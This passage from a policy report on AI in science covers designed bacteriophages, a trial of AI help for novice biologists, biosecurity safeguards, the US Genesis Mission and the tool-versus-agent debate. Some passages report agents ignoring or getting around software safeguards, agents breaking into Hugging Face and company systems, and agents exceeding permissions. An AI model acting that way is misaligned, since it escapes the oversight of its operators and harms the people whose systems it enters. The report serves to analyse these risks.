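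In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors hope to use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria can become resistant to phages too. In the laboratory, the team tested a mixture of its designs on two strains of bacteria that resisted a well-known natural phage. The mixture quickly overcame the resistance, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. Nobody has yet treated a patient with the designed phages.

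The models generated thousands of genomes. The researchers made nearly 300 of the most promising, and 16 worked. A success rate of about one in twenty is impressive for complete genomes, since a single wrong letter can ruin one. But about 95% of the designs failed after passing every check the team could do on a computer, even though the team had started from one of the best-studied viruses in biology. *From prompts to genomes* notes more generally that a model can score a DNA sequence as entirely natural when it doesn't produce a working organism.

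King and colleagues took several precautions. They worked with bacteriophages, which don't infect people, as Science News explains in *AI generated its first working genome*, and used a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria in the main experiments. They also checked that the designed viruses infected only their intended host. Evo 2's developers had already left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. When people prompted the model for such viruses, it returned only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

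### How much a chatbot helps a beginner

The members of King's team were trained biologists. Many people who worry about misuse are more concerned about those without training, because the years it takes to learn laboratory work have so far kept most people from doing anything dangerous with biology. If a chatbot could replace that training, many more people might be able to do serious harm.

The best test of this so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Everybody could use the internet, and about half could also use the best language models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on tasks that stood in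 for the steps of producing a virus, such as growing cells.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. This is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because with nine successes in total the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

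The intermediate results favour AI a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect but makes a large effect unlikely, at least for those models and beginners. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

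Participants with AI rated its help lower as the weeks passed, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This fits the idea that much laboratory work is a manual skill, which is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to combine the steps into one project. It was harder in others, because participants could work only during sessions and had only four hours of training in how to use AI. The main limitation is that the models are more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

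AI companies test newer models, but mostly without such trials. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. That uplift is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded group with trained staff can use advice that a beginner can't. A model can therefore be a serious concern while still below the threshold. Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators.

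### When an agent runs the tools

Biological design tools need an expert to prepare their input and interpret their output. Chatbots can explain things to beginners but are mediocre at designing proteins. An agent can combine the two. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, describes how agents can help a user choose a specialised tool, run it and interpret the results. It cites recent tests in which agents could already carry out the first steps of choosing and operating biological tools. The Forum is an industry body of AI companies and also helped to fund Hong's trial.

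AI agents that can run biological design tools complicate the distinction between misuse and agentic risk. A protein model by itself adds nothing to agentic risk, but an agent that can run one could use it to pursue goals nobody intended. The Forum lists loss of control among its concerns for this reason, though it describes a future danger and reports no case of it.

The combination also weakens safeguards inside the tools. The Forum reports that early experiments suggest agents may ignore or get around a safeguard in a single piece of software. It therefore wants safeguards in the general model, the software around it and the tool. An AI company can supply the first two for its own agents, but a university group that publishes a protein model has little control over which agents people connect to it.

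### How few biology models have safeguards

For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, collected 1,196 biological AI models, most of them released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before their release. The largest general language models raise these figures, since 95% of them have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models (fewer than 20). In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of about 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, so the proportion hasn't obviously improved.

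The figures overstate the problem, because many of these models do things that few attackers would find useful, and safeguards on them would achieve little. The share of *dangerous* models with safeguards would be more informative, but calculating it requires assessing how dangerous the models are, which developers rarely do. Epoch AI also counted only the safeguards that developers had documented, and didn't check whether those safeguards worked.

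Some developers do assess their own models. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viral proteins, rates the model's risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. The reasoning is sensible, but the developers who made this assessment also wanted to publish the model. Testing general language models for dangerous biological abilities before release is now standard, but universities produce most of the specialised models, and small research groups seldom have a biosecurity expert to ask.

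### What each protection costs research

Developers of biology models have often left dangerous data out of training, as with Evo 2. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. The models trained without them were worse at tasks on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but almost as good on everything else, so a biologist who studies crops or cancer would lose little by using them.

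Virologists are the most affected when a model can't predict how a mutation changes a human virus. Such a model is less useful to an attacker, but also to someone designing a vaccine against next year's strain. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* mentions biosafety concerns among the reasons virologists have made limited use of models such as Evo. The paper also presents a model trained on viruses, so knowledge missing from one model may end up in another.

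The protection also doesn't last once developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the missing data restored the lost performance with modest resources. Leaving out data may still stop casual misuse, and it works much better for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

Developers can restrict a sensitive tool to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 for defence, to look for worrying genes in samples that contain DNA from many organisms. Its code is private, and each request for it is reviewed. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes a similar scheme that OpenAI has set up for partners in biodefence and public health.

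A two-week wait hardly matters in a vaccine project that takes years, but it may stop a student who wants to try an idea over a weekend from ever applying. Unfairness is probably the bigger problem. Trump and colleagues worry that only people with government contracts and famous employers will count as trusted defenders. They want to include diagnostic laboratories and scientists in the regions where outbreaks are likely to do most harm. Withholding code also makes it harder for other scientists to check the results.

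**Refusing dangerous requests.** A company that hosts a model can check each request. SecureBio, in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, points out that nearly all use of AI in biology is legitimate, which makes even small error rates expensive. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are malicious, and that a filter catches all of them but also refuses 1% of the legitimate ones. It then refuses

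$$0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}000$$

harmless requests, or about 1,000 for every malicious one. (The figures are invented.) That may be worth it if the ten could cause a pandemic. It isn't if the answers were in any textbook, so the filter should be strict on a few subjects and leave the rest of biology alone. LawZero's guardrail would face the same trade-off.

**Screening DNA orders.** Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from companies, which can check who is ordering and whether the sequence resembles something dangerous. This screening places little burden on ordinary researchers, because their orders rarely raise questions. Unlike protections built into a model, it works whichever AI system produced the design and whether or not that system's weights are public.

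Screening has to keep up with the design tools, however, because checks for similarity to known threats become less reliable as AI designs move further from anything in nature. According to the Frontier Model Forum, updated screening software can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has altered, but its makers will have to keep adapting it. Screening also depends on every supplier taking part, and an open letter in June 2026 was still calling for it to become mandatory. Screening does not cover toxic chemicals, which governments have to control by regulating the sale of their ingredients.

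If a developer keeps a model's weights private and lets researchers use it only through a website, the developer can monitor requests, refuse some and withdraw the model later. The AlphaFold 3 server, for example, does not make predictions for certain viral proteins. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a developer-controlled programming interface, while 23% have open weights.

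This protection probably hinders research the most of the five. Of the 1,196 models, 253 are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, an open family of protein models. Much of this work would have been slower or impossible without access to the original models' weights. A hospital may also be unwilling to send patients' DNA data to another organisation's computers.

Screening DNA orders seems to be the most worthwhile safeguard, since it burdens few honest people and helps prevent misuse of models that are already public. More burdensome restrictions make most sense for the few models that are good at predicting or designing human viruses.

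### Open tools can't be recalled

The case for publishing biology models is strong. AlphaFold's free predictions reached laboratories that could never have built such a system, and Evo 2's developers hope their model will do the same. In the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, a director at NVIDIA says the release gives scientists around the world a new partner against disease. NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on, so it benefits from their use, but the phage results give his claim some support. Published models could also help defenders in an outbreak of an unknown virus, because a laboratory with its own copy of a good model could start on a vaccine or diagnostic test without asking permission.

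Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. Anyone who downloads them can change them in any way, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for language models, calls the defining challenge of open weights. If somebody finds a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can't remove it from the copies people have already downloaded. A developer who keeps the weights private can still decide to publish them later.

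That argument supports waiting only when developers might learn something important in the meantime. They probably wouldn't learn anything important by delaying a model that predicts whether enzymes survive heat, so the delay would slow research without any benefit. But if a model designs whole viral genomes, a few months of testing could show whether its designs work outside the virus family King's team chose, and whether existing DNA screening would catch the dangerous ones.

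Keeping weights private may only delay public access to similar capabilities. Open language models tend to trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, according to *Deep Ignorance*, and specialised biology models are much smaller and cheaper to train. Trump and colleagues therefore want developers to use the period before release to strengthen defences. In their cybersecurity example, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws before wider release.

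A laboratory can't fix a weakness in a population's immunity as quickly as a company can fix a program. A 2026 White House order allows 30 days for government testing of cyber models, which Trump and colleagues consider too short for biology. They would end each delay when a specific task is complete, such as an independent audit or an update to DNA screening. They also want developers to publish what changed during the delay, because otherwise a company could call its commercial head start a safety measure.

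## The Genesis Mission and other government programmes

A government that funds hundreds of research projects can choose the kinds of AI system, attach safety conditions to the money and ask for results. This gives it much more control over how AI is used than a university group has over a biology model it publishes. The United States has run a government programme of this kind, the Genesis Mission, since November 2025. Britain and the European Union have smaller ones.

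### Aims, money and partners

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, applies this goal to the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

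The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the aim as doubling R&D output. That is an easier goal, since a country can double its output by spending twice as much. Doubling productivity in ten years means raising it by about 7.2% a year:

$$2^{1/10} \approx 1.072$$

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that American research productivity, measured as the economy's productivity growth relative to research effort, has been halving about every 13 years. On that measure, the mission would first have to stop a long decline. If AI made every step it affected three times as fast, those steps would have to take up three quarters of an average project's time for the project to go twice as fast, according to the speed-up formula.

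More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). If both sums count towards the total, the department provides roughly 30% of it. The National Science Foundation is putting more than $400 million into 20 test beds for experiments and $100 million into datasets that should work much like the Protein Data Bank, which AlphaFold needed for its training.

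Companies mostly contribute in kind. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the 24 organisations that had signed agreements by December 2025. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies later pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The companies set the prices of what they donate, so the cost to them may be much lower than the pledged amount. A laboratory that builds its work around a free model may have to pay for it later.

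Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis-related work at about $468 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money limits the mission.

Some of the money may come from other research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) notes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, warned that cuts elsewhere in government could hold science back, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Moving money from ordinary projects to AI projects would hurt the researchers who lose their grants. It would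 also make the mission harder to judge, because the AI projects would produce more results even if AI made nobody more productive.

### Thirty-three problems

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 challenges. Nine concern threats to national security and four concern health. None concerns education or names climate change as its subject.

The health challenges are close to what Bengio has in mind. One would combine many years of data on genes, chemicals in the environment and people's health to find out which exposures cause chronic disease, and at what age. Automated laboratories would test common chemicals to fill gaps in the data. Like Bengio's idea, this challenge involves searching for causal theories and using experiments to tell them apart.

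Another challenge is to halve drug development time within ten years and so double the number of treatments that reach patients. In the earlier example, 8 of a drug's 12 years came after the laboratory stage, so cutting the total to 6 would require shorter trials or faster approval. The department therefore seems right to plan to look for early signs that a drug works and for new uses of existing drugs, which can skip some safety tests.

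Halving the time wouldn't double the number of drugs, however. Suppose companies start trials of 100 candidates a year and 8 of them eventually reach patients. If development takes half as long, those 8 arrive years earlier, which helps patients a lot. But after a temporary rise during the changeover, the number of new drugs returns to 8 a year. To get 16, companies would have to start with twice as many equally good candidates or double the success rate.

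The challenge closest to climate research is predicting water supplies weeks to years ahead, which includes work on clouds and the water cycle. The department wants those predictions mainly for energy production. Better power grids, nuclear reactors and fusion could all reduce emissions, but a challenge on underground energy covers oil and gas as well as geothermal heat. The mission could easily help the climate in one project and harm it in another, and the list of challenges does not require anyone to add up emissions across projects.

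One of the security challenges includes better screening of DNA orders, which was the most promising of the safeguards against the misuse of biology models. Another would use agents to speed up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

### Agents with security rules

Trump's order for the Genesis Mission asks for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy promised the first 278 project teams access to software for building agents, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In July 2026, the department showed a recorded demonstration of the mission's platform, on which researchers can choose an advanced AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase to go through. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the platform will also offer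 agents that run simulations, and that users can connect their own tools.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards worth $159 million. One team will make the database of known RNA structures five times as large, so that models can learn from it. Another will build tools to predict and design enzymes. Neither project needs an AI agent, but a third, MAESTRO, will use several to map and manage underground reservoirs of heat, and a fourth is meant to run particle accelerators autonomously. The department now calls all of this "Super Intelligence", though the term usually means AI far beyond human ability.

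An agent that tunes an accelerator can do little outside the machine, so it poses much less danger than a general assistant with access to the internet. The weapons work is more troubling. In one planned workflow, AI would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium and give scientists only the best options to review. The scientists could reject a bad proposal, but they might never learn that the system had discarded a better or safer one.

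The order requires cybersecurity, protection of classified data and strict vetting of users. These rules address theft and misuse but do little about agentic risk, because an agent can exceed its permissions while working for a vetted scientist. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test that their own developer had set. The order contains no rules on how agents should behave, and the yearly report it requires must cover discoveries, partnerships and training but need not cover incidents.

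As part of the mission, the department and the company Arcee AI are building Genesis-Science-1, a model intended to carry out computing projects from plan to final report. According to Arcee AI (2026), the model will work in isolated environments, and the system around it will record every prompt, code change and tool use. People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources. These precautions are sensible for a research agent, but they are part of the system around the model, and Arcee plans to release the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights will be able to run the model without logging or human approval.

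By November 2026, the mission had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. About 70 organisations had joined its consortium, and teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. None of this is evidence that science has become more productive, but most projects began in the summer or later, so it is too early to expect any.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government published its AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, backed by up to £137 million. In the same month, the European Commission started a €107 million pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. Both are small compared with Genesis, although Britain and the EU also pay for computers and research through other programmes.

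Health has a larger place in the British strategy than in Genesis. The strategy's first mission is drug discovery, and it aims by 2030 to produce trial-ready drugs within 100 days. This is very ambitious, since Insilico says it needs 13 months on average just to choose a candidate, and achieving it would not shorten the trials themselves. The strategy's other priorities include fusion and new materials, which could help with climate change. RAISE covers many fields, including health and the environment. None of the three programmes makes research on education a priority.

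Both programmes put much of their effort into data, computing power and training scientists to use AI, which would be useful with or without agents. The British strategy also supports automated laboratories. ARIA, the British agency that helped fund the mathematics of Scientist AI, also pays other teams to build AI agents that do research. Funding both is reasonable for an agency that wants to try several approaches, and ARIA could compare the two by testing them on the same problems.

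RAISE connects science and safety most clearly, with one part for using AI in science and another for basic research on AI, including work on making advanced systems safe. But the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so most of its rules might not apply to an agent used only in a laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but it is separate from the science strategy.

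### More papers on fewer topics

All three programmes assume that AI raises the output of science as a whole. A tool's usefulness doesn't prove this, because researchers may move to the problems that suit the tool, as some structural biologists seem to have done after AlphaFold.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues looked for such effects in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its results against experts' judgements. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that had used AI with the share of AI papers it found.

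Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI triples a scientist's output. Ambitious and well-funded people may adopt new tools first. Prolific people are also more likely to have used AI at least once. If every paper had a 5% chance of involving AI, the chance that a scientist had used it would be

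$$1 - 0.95^{2} \approx 10\%$$

for someone with two papers, and

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

for someone with twenty. Users would then have more papers on average even if AI made no difference to anybody's work. Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing people at the same stage of their careers, but not for every difference in talent or money.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than the same number of other papers. In later papers, scientists who built on the same piece of AI research also engaged with one another's work 22% less. The team attributes this to AI drawing scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, where it automates established work instead of opening new areas.

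The narrowing is small, and it doesn't mean scientists have abandoned 5% of their subjects, because the total range could still grow if AI papers add to the others rather than replace them. But the result agrees with what Mohnen and Gans found for protein structures. It also matters for LawZero's position, because most of the AI systems in these papers were ordinary predictors rather than agents, so removing agents wouldn't make subjects with good data less attractive. Scientist AI could help if it proposed experiments where people know least, although information gain only covers theories already under consideration.

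### The paper that MIT disowned

A randomised trial would settle much of this, and in late 2024 there seemed to be one. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, that product innovation rose by 17%, and that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the weakest gained little.

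Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, and his MIT colleague David Autor praised the paper in the press. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. When they couldn't resolve his doubts, they went to MIT, which began a confidential review.

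MIT said in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint site and withdrawn from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and said that the author was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy and didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong. Until they do, none of the paper's figures can be used as evidence, including the more pessimistic ones.

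Many capable people believed the results, partly because they were what an economist might expect. The gains shrank from materials to patents to products, as they should if later steps are bottlenecks. Readers also couldn't check the results, because the company was anonymous and its data were private. The person who raised the alarm knew the field, and he asked about the laboratory rather than the statistics.

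Much of the other evidence on AI in science, including Insilico's 13 months and Isomorphic's doubled accuracy, also comes from companies whose data outsiders can't fully examine. There is no sign that anyone invented those figures, but a government shouldn't base a budget on them until others can check them.

### Faster than anyone can understand

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that progress could slow even if AI increases the number of findings. They point out that the number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, while by several measures progress has not kept up. They compare faster production with adding lanes to a motorway where a toll booth causes the queue. If progress is limited by how quickly scientists can check, understand and build on new work, more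 papers will add to the backlog.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are important, and that its scientists can study 200 carefully. If they can't tell in advance which ones matter, they will come across about

$$200 \times \frac{100}{1{,}000} = 20$$

important papers. AI then triples the number of papers to 3,000, of which 150 are important. There are more important papers than before, but the scientists now come across only

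$$200 \times \frac{150}{3{,}000} = 10$$

of them. (The figures are invented.) Johan Chu and James Evans found something similar in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). In fields that publish more papers each year, citations go increasingly to work that is already famous, and new ideas have more trouble getting noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors in the use of machine learning. In 2023, they listed 17 fields in which other researchers had found a total of 294 papers with information about the answers leaking into the data that the model learned from. This made the model's predictions look better than they were. Their other worry is that good predictions can prolong belief in a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled the Earth could improve their predictions by adding more circles to their model. A neural network would have been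 excellent at that, and might have delayed the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Researchers disagree about whether science has slowed. Michael Park and colleagues reported in 2023 that papers had become much less disruptive since 1945, but Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline came largely from gaps in the data, such as papers recorded as having no references. Bloom and colleagues think each new idea takes more work to find. If so, one would expect the number of papers to rise while progress stays steady, and science needs to produce more to avoid slowing down further.

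AI can also help scientists choose which papers to study. If a program sorts papers well enough that half of the 200 papers they study are important, they will find 100 important papers, ten times as many as before. But if everyone uses the same program, they could all read the same papers, which would narrow science again.

How much understanding matters depends partly on what people want from the research. An Indian farmer can use a good monsoon forecast without anyone understanding how the network produced it, but a doctor who wants to know why a drug helps some patients and harms others needs an explanation. LawZero has a fairly strong case for questions like the doctor's, because Scientist AI is supposed to produce explicit theories that people can read and test. The research agent Kosmos also produces explanations, but they were the least reliable part of its reports.

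Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that AI could slow science, but not that it is doing so. Their argument is most convincing when applied to agents that write up findings faster than anyone can check them. It is much weaker for AlphaFold, which removed a bottleneck and was followed by more basic research.

### What to fund and what to measure

Hao and colleagues recommend AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. The National Science Foundation's datasets and the RNA project already do some of this. A programme meant to speed up research and reduce the risks of agents would fund much more of it, especially in fields where data are scarce, because good data help predictors at least as much as agents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a national investment in AI tools that stay under human control.

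Narayanan and Kapoor want funders to study what slows research down before paying to speed it up, and to support tools that find errors in published work. Britain has started with fellowships for research on how AI is changing science. In drug development, a study of bottlenecks might well show that recruiting patients faster would help more than another program that designs molecules.

Genesis is in a good position to compare AI agents with models that only advise researchers, since hundreds of teams will share one platform. There is a scientific reason to accept the added risk of agents only if they lead to more confirmed findings. In that case, the layered safeguards that the Frontier Model Forum recommends would be a reasonable condition for funding.

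The programme could also find out whether it works. The British Academy already awards some small grants by lottery among applications that reviewers consider good enough. Suppose that Genesis took 300 proposals of similar quality, gave half of them an award with access to its platform, and gave the rest an ordinary grant of the same size. By the rule for trials in schools, groups of 150 could detect a difference of

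$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{150}} \approx 0.33 \text{ SD}$$

That is too imprecise to detect a small benefit. But if the platform came close to doubling a team's output, the trial should show it, unless output varies enormously between teams.

Independent laboratories could repeat a random sample of the Genesis Mission's findings, and the programme could report how many held up, what each one cost and how long it took. Counting papers would be the wrong measure because AI makes them easier to produce. Reviewers could also check whether the projects were becoming concentrated in a few subjects. For safety, every team could report each time an agent went beyond its permissions and how many hours its agents had run, so that others could calculate a rate. The Secretary of Energy already has to send the president an annual report on Genesis and could include these figures without a new law.

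## Proposals to build tools and hold back agents

A government can steer its own research programme towards predictors, but companies can still build agents with their own money. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants laws to stop them from building the most dangerous kind. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he proposes forbidding AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and building nearly everything else.

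### Aguirre's line between tools and AGI

Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as the breadth of what a system can do, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He calls a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it matches or exceeds top human ability on all three. He would keep AGI and anything beyond it off limits until people know how to build it safely.

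Aguirre describes what people should build instead in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He considers systems with only one of three properties, autonomy, generality and high capability, the least problematic. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, while AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is very capable but does only one thing. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he wants developers to manage them carefully. He compares the difference between a tool and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that tools are harmless.

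Bengio and colleagues divide agency into different parts, but they also want to leave out at least one ingredient of a dangerous system. Aguirre would clearly permit AlphaFold and the AI weather models. He would allow Scientist AI with care, since it would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. Kosmos, which chooses its own research tasks for up to 12 hours, is harder to place, and it gets closer to Aguirre's limit whenever its developers give it a better model.

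Aguirre wants tools that act by themselves to come with a guarantee, which he defines as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Engineers already calculate failure rates for other dangerous machines. Nobody can do this yet for a large neural network, and this inability is also the main gap in LawZero's safety theorem. Aguirre hopes that software will eventually prove properties such as "a person can switch this off", but for now such proofs work only for short programs and simple properties.

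To enforce the line, governments would measure the computing power used for AI and cap how much developers may use to train or run a system. Aguirre thinks the caps are enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits.

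The liability rule seems better targeted than the caps, because a cap on computing power limits a system's size regardless of what the system does. A cap could block a harmless climate model but allow an efficient agent, and governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of that time. The best systems are now much more capable, and agents built on them broke into real companies' computers in 2026. A law passed now might have to ban products that people already use, which is harder than banning something nobody has built.

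### How much tools could provide

Aguirre claims that Tool AI can give people "(almost) everything" they want from AI. He points out that people have hardly begun to use the systems they have, and that some of the most capable ones, including those for scientific prediction, are narrow. He argues that since biologists and chemists already exist, the way to speed up medicine is to give them better tools.

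He accepts that it would take longer to cure all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". But cures are of little use if AI causes a war or a collapse of society first. People who wait can build AGI once it is safe, so almost everyone will still benefit.

Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on how long the wait is. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. Over 90% of people alive today would still be alive to benefit after ten years, but probably fewer than half after fifty.

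The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, imagines a world that has built AI tools and held back agents in *AI Pathways* (2025). In its Tool AI scenario for 2035, AI speeds up science while people keep making the important decisions. The scenario can make restraint easier to picture, but it isn't evidence of how much restraint would delay cures.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much more from general AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he imagines treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

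Amodei had in mind an AI that would do almost everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments, rather than a tool for biologists to use. He argues that skill must matter more than luck in research, because a small number of researchers make many of the most important discoveries, often several each. If so, a data centre full of highly skilled AI researchers could make many more such discoveries. Aguirre replies that nobody needs "a million digital geniuses", because there are millions of human scientists whose talent AI tools could bring out.

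Amodei's figures imply that biology would go ten times as fast. Under the speed-up formula, that would require AI to affect at least 90% of the time a project takes, but trials and approval alone took 8 years of the 12-year drug project in the earlier example. Amodei answers that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and that trials can show a large effect in less time.

Amodei could also be right about the total amount of progress without any single project going ten times as fast, because companies could test ten times as many drugs at once. But if each drug still needed 8 years, the extra ones would start to reach patients only towards the end of his timeframe of 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year.

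### RAND's two worlds

Nobody has measured how much of this progress tools alone could deliver. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates the difference for the economy as a whole. He compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where it can replace them. Output $Y$ in Tool World is

$$Y = K^{0.35}\,(A L)^{0.65}$$

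where $K$ is the stock of machines and buildings, $A$ the level of technology and $L$ the number of human workers. In Agent World, it is

$$Y = K^{0.35}\,\left[A\,(L + \omega N)\right]^{0.65}$$

where $N$ is the number of AI agents and $\omega$ is how many human workers each agent can replace.

The number of people grows slowly, but companies can increase $N$ by buying computers, and sometime between 2026 and 2030 the agents also become able to copy themselves. Sytsma assumes that an agent does the work of 1 to 10 ordinary workers or 1 to 20 researchers. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90% more productive. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

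Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different values for the uncertain quantities. The simulated economy grew by an average of 1.8% a year without the new AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, and Tool World's was 3% larger than an economy without the new AI.

A few simulations with explosive growth raise the average a good deal. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6%, so in a typical simulation its economy would end up larger than Tool World's by a factor of about

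$$\left(\frac{1.046}{1.020}\right)^{20} \approx 1.65$$

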